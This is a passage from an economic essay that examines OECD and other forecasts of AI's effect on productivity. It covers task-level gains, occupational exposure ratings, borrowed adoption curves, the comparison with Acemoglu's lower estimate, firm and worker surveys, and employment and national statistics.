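Most of these results suggest that 30% may be too high for ordinary work with the tools of 2023 to 2025. It could also be too low for later years, because the forecasts hold the task-level gain at 30% for ten years, and that figure comes from tools of 2020 to 2023. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

METR tracks this progress by how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. The blogger Philipp Dubach puts that length at 719 minutes, or about a day and a half of work, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That length has doubled roughly every 128 days since 2023. According to *Vibe Coding*, agents at the payments company Stripe now produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week with no human-written code. None of the seven studies behind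 the 30% tested anything comparable.

*Miracle or Myth?* answered the objection in November 2024. It considered the possible impact of current AI, with a few extensions such as added software and robotics, and said it was too early to judge what future systems would do. In the 2026 appendix, Filippucci and colleagues do allow for larger gains from better models. They cite a 2024 experiment by Ali Merali, who found that translators worked about 12% faster for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their AI model.

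The reply is reasonable if the question is what would happen if today's AI spread through the economy, but it works less well for a ten-year forecast. The extensions increase the number of tasks that AI can help with but keep the gain on each task at 30%, except in the scenario with very large, concentrated gains, which raises it in a few sectors. The OECD's own *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) treats a plateau at about today's capabilities as one of four plausible paths, alongside slower, continued and faster progress. Keeping the gain at 30% amounts to assuming that AI plateaus at its 2023 level, which it has already passed.

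However, better models will not raise the gain in proportion to their test scores. Dubach notes that METR's test tasks are cleaner than real production work, and that performance on messier tasks may improve more slowly. People also have to check what the agents produce. The evidence is good enough to reject a constant gain for software, but not to estimate a new figure for the whole economy.

A forecaster also can't just put a much larger number into the formula, because it overstates the effect of large gains. Suppose an agent cuts the time a person spends on a task from eight hours to one hour of instructing and checking. Output per hour on that task rises by 700%. If half of a firm's work is like this, the formula multiplies 700% by 50% and gives a gain of 350%. But the other half of the work takes as long as ever, so what used to take 16 hours now takes nine, and the firm produces 78%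 more. Even an agent that needed no supervision could at most double the firm's output, unless the firm shifted towards the work that agents do.

For a 30% gain, the shortcut is only slightly off, giving 15% where the exact answer is 13%. With capable agents, the exact calculation becomes essential, and it still gives a large result. If 23% of firms in a sector made the 78% gain, the sector's productivity would rise by about 18% over the decade, compared with about 3.5% under the OECD assumption.

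## How many tasks AI covers and how fast firms adopt it

The 30% gain applies only to tasks that AI can speed up, and only in firms that use it. A forecaster therefore also needs exposure and the adoption rate, which the experiments don't provide. Filippucci and his co-authors take exposure from ratings of job tasks and adoption from the history of electricity, computers and mobile phones.

### Rating thousands of tasks

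The ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a 2023 language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering the quality. If the model alone couldn't, they judged whether it could with extra software, such as a program that lets it search a company's files. Some of the raters were people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4 also rated the tasks.

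An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass. If an insurance clerk has 20 tasks and 12 of them pass, the job is 60% exposed. A sector's exposure is an average over its occupations. By this measure, exposure is 50–80% in finance and similar services and 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. The higher figures assume the extra software. According to Filippucci and colleagues, the five most exposed sectors produce about a quarter of US output but only around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan.

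The halving threshold implies a much larger gain than 30%. Halving the time for a task doubles output per hour, so if the ratings were accurate and workers used AI that well, the average gain on exposed tasks would be at least 100%. Of the seven studies the authors list in their 2026 appendix, only the small Copilot trial found a time saving of more than half. The raters were probably judging what AI could do under good conditions, whereas the experiments measured what workers achieved. The threshold also excludes tasks where AI saves less time, say a quarter, which would also add to growth.

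The 30% is based on only the most precise of those studies. They tested a handful of tasks, and the forecasts apply their average gain to thousands that nobody has tested. A rating doesn't show how much an untested task would gain, because it records only whether the task passes the threshold. Drafting a press release and checking a tax return might both pass but have very different gains.

O*NET doesn't record how many hours each task takes, so a five-minute task can count as much as one that takes all morning. Its task lists also describe American jobs, and an Italian bookkeeper may do different work from an American one. Filippucci and colleagues show that other researchers' exposure measures rank occupations in much the same order. This supports the ranking, but all of these measures could still be wrong about how exposed occupations are.

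The scenario with robots needs a separate measure for physical work, so the authors use the share of each sector's occupations that rank in the top third for routine manual tasks. This measures how repetitive the work is, which is only a rough guide to whether a robot could do it.

### Borrowed adoption curves

For the 2024 paper, the authors lined up AI with earlier technologies by the date of each one's "user-friendly breakthrough". They chose the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and the launch of ChatGPT for AI. The low scenario, in which 23% of firms use AI after ten years, follows electricity. The high scenario of 40% follows computers and the internet. These figures depend heavily on the starting dates. Companies were buying mainframes in the 1950s, and counting from then would give very low computer adoption after ten years.

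The G7 paper replaced the two fixed rates with S-shaped curves, on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On a standard S-shaped curve, if every firm eventually adopts, the yearly increase in adoption is proportional to the share of firms that have adopted multiplied by the share that haven't. The technology therefore spreads almost three times as fast at 50% adoption as at 10%.

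The authors also added a faster path based on mobile phones. Across the three paths, Filippucci and colleagues project that 30% to about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany will have adopted AI by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. (Chaar and colleagues give the slow US path as 23%, so the papers differ slightly at the bottom.)

All these rates count only regular use in core business, because the formula gives each adopter the full gain on every exposed task. But the questions about AI differ between national surveys, and the authors had to estimate current adoption in the United Kingdom and Japan from digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of industries.

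Many economists think AI is spreading through the economy faster than earlier waves of automation. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) make this claim in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank. One reason to expect this is that offices can use language models with the computers and internet connections they already have, while factories had to install wiring and motors to use electricity.

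Chaar and colleagues answer a version of this objection when they explain their very low forecasts for countries far from the technological frontier. They argue that using AI throughout a firm is costly, and that the available indicators show such use rising slowly even in advanced economies. A subscription may be cheap, but the firm must also connect the model to its data, train its staff and redesign the work around it. The mobile-phone path partly allows for the objection, but the comparison is generous because people could start using a mobile phone without reorganising anything.

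These costs also help explain the J-curve, the early dip in productivity that US manufacturers saw when they adopted industrial AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who named the "productivity J-curve", explained it partly as a measurement problem. When staff spend months redesigning a process, the statistics count their hours as an input but don't count the new process as output, so measured productivity drops. Later the new process helps produce goods and services that the statistics do count, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity.

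A ten-year average leaves out this dip. Suppose the formula predicts a gain of 3.5% over a decade for a sector, or 0.34 percentage points (pp) a year. If the sector's productivity instead fell by 1% over the first three years, it would have to grow by more than 0.6 pp a year over the other seven to reach the same total. Weak early figures are therefore compatible with the forecast. The S-shaped adoption curves also put most of the gains later in the decade.

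### Why Acemoglu's forecast is so much lower

Acemoglu uses similar experiments and the same task ratings, but his estimate of the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is less than a third of the one in the OECD authors' low scenario. The table compares the two calculations. The OECD authors' exposure figure of 35% is implied by their published result.

| Factor | Low scenario, Filippucci and colleagues | Acemoglu | Ratio |
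|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level gain | 30% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Part of the gain that counts towards TFP | All of it | Labour's share of costs, about 53% | 1.9 |
| Exposure | About 35% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
| Adoption after ten years | 23% | 23% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | About 2.4% | 0.66% | 3.7 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from exposure and from Acemoglu's decision to count only savings on labour. With his exposure figure, the low scenario would fall from 2.4% to 1.4%, and counting only labour savings as well would lower it to 0.7%. The experiments account for almost none of the gap. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of the 14% gain in customer support and the 40% time saving in professional writing.

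The exposure figures differ although both calculations start from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Eloundou and colleagues count about 15% of US tasks as exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% when software is added. In the OECD papers, Filippucci and his colleagues describe their baseline as language models alone, but its exposure figure of 35% is more than twice the one Eloundou and colleagues give for that case. It is close to an intermediate measure that gives half weight to tasks needing extra software. The low scenario therefore probably already includes some of that software. With an exposure of 15%, that scenario would produce a gain of only about 1% over the decade.

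The adoption rates match, but for different reasons. Acemoglu took his 23% from an estimate by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of how much of the work that computer vision could do would be profitable to automate within ten years. Renting a language model costs far less than building a vision system for one factory, so this estimate is a weak basis for forecasting the use of chatbots and agents.

Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. Harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, should yield smaller gains. This is a fair criticism of applying one average to thousands of tasks. But his exposure figure looks too low for the AI of 2026, which can do far more than the models that Eloundou and colleagues had in mind.

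The gap is wider in the authors' high-adoption scenario. It assumes that half of all tasks are exposed to AI and 40% of firms adopt it, so a 30% gain on those tasks becomes a 6% aggregate gain over the decade, nine times Acemoglu's figure.

### What firms and workers report

The low adoption path, on which adoption would reach only 23% in 2034, already looks out of date. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites US Census Bureau research in which 18% of American firms used AI in a business function in late 2025 and early 2026. In the OECD countries, an average of 20% of all firms and more than 52% of large firms used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026).

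Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, so counting firms understates how much of the economy it reaches. In the United States, 18% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 32% of workers. The forecasts use the share of firms as a multiplier, even though a bank with 50,000 staff affects national productivity far more than a shop with five.

Other features of the surveys overstate adoption for this purpose. Official questions about AI often cover older tools as well as language models. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that European firms' adoption of AI was associated with higher labour productivity, and that the link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. The exposure ratings concern language models, so they shouldn't be combined with an adoption rate that includes a factory's inspection cameras.

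Broader survey questions produce much higher adoption rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. With a 30% gain and 35% exposure, that rate would mean AI had already raised productivity by about 7%. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

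Light use helps to explain the contradiction. The executives who took part used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If their staff use it as lightly, most of these firms are far from using AI on every exposed task. This supports the authors' decision to count only regular use in core business, and suggests that even the official rate of 18% may include many firms that do not meet their definition.

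The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, near the bottom of the 0.4–0.9 range in the 2024 paper.

Workers report much larger effects. European Central Bank economists found that the share of euro-area workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). The median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) adds that only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, which lowers the overall saving to about 3.8% of hours.

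If all of the saved time went into extra output, labour productivity would be about 4% higher. The low scenario for the United States implies a gain of about 3.6% over a decade. This could mean that a large part of the reported saving never becomes output, or that the low scenario is much too cautious. The first explanation has more support. The reported savings are workers' own estimates, and such estimates proved badly wrong in METR's first trial. The central bank's economists also warn that saved time raises productivity only if people use it to produce more.

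### Jobs and the national statistics

Productivity can rise when firms produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer. The second is uncommon so far. For its 2026 surveys, the OECD questioned more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. It published preliminary results on 1 December, which Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) reports. Of the employers that used AI, 39% had taken on staff over the past year and 11% had cut jobs, compared with 12% of other employers that had cut jobs. Among employers using AI, 71% expected no effect on their headcount in the coming year.

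These results mean that if AI has made the average adopter much more productive, most of the gain must have gone into extra output. They don't show that AI creates jobs, since growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

Danish records show a different pattern in small firms. Bonin and colleagues followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier path. By late 2025, the adopters had fallen 11% further below their earlier path than firms without AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than dismissing those they had. If output had stayed on its earlier path, an 11% shortfall in staff would mean about 12% more output per worker, close to the 15% that the OECD formula gives for an adopter with half its tasks exposed. But employment figures don't measure sales, so these firms may also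 have been selling less.

The debate over whether AI's gains show up in national statistics has centred on the United States. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Output had held up while revised figures showed much weaker job growth. He took this as a sign that American firms were leaving the costly early part of the J-curve and starting to benefit from AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued the same month that AI still didn't show up in the data on productivity, employment or inflation.

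If Brynjolfsson's reading is meant to explain the whole acceleration, AI would have had to add 1.3 percentage points in a single year, which is the top of the G7 paper's range. Yet fewer than one in five American firms used AI in a business function in 2025. Heavy investment in equipment, including data centres, can also raise labour productivity, as can slower hiring while sales keep growing. AI may well have contributed, but the executives' answers make it unlikely that it was the main cause.

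European Central Bank economists think the time workers save by using AI may already be partly visible in the euro area's productivity figures, which have improved for several quarters.

More years of data will help only slowly. If productivity growth varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 pp for reasons unrelated to AI, its average over ten years would still have a standard error of about 0.3 pp. A contribution from AI of 0.4 pp a year, the bottom of the authors' range for the United States, would be hard to distinguish from chance even at the end of the forecast period.
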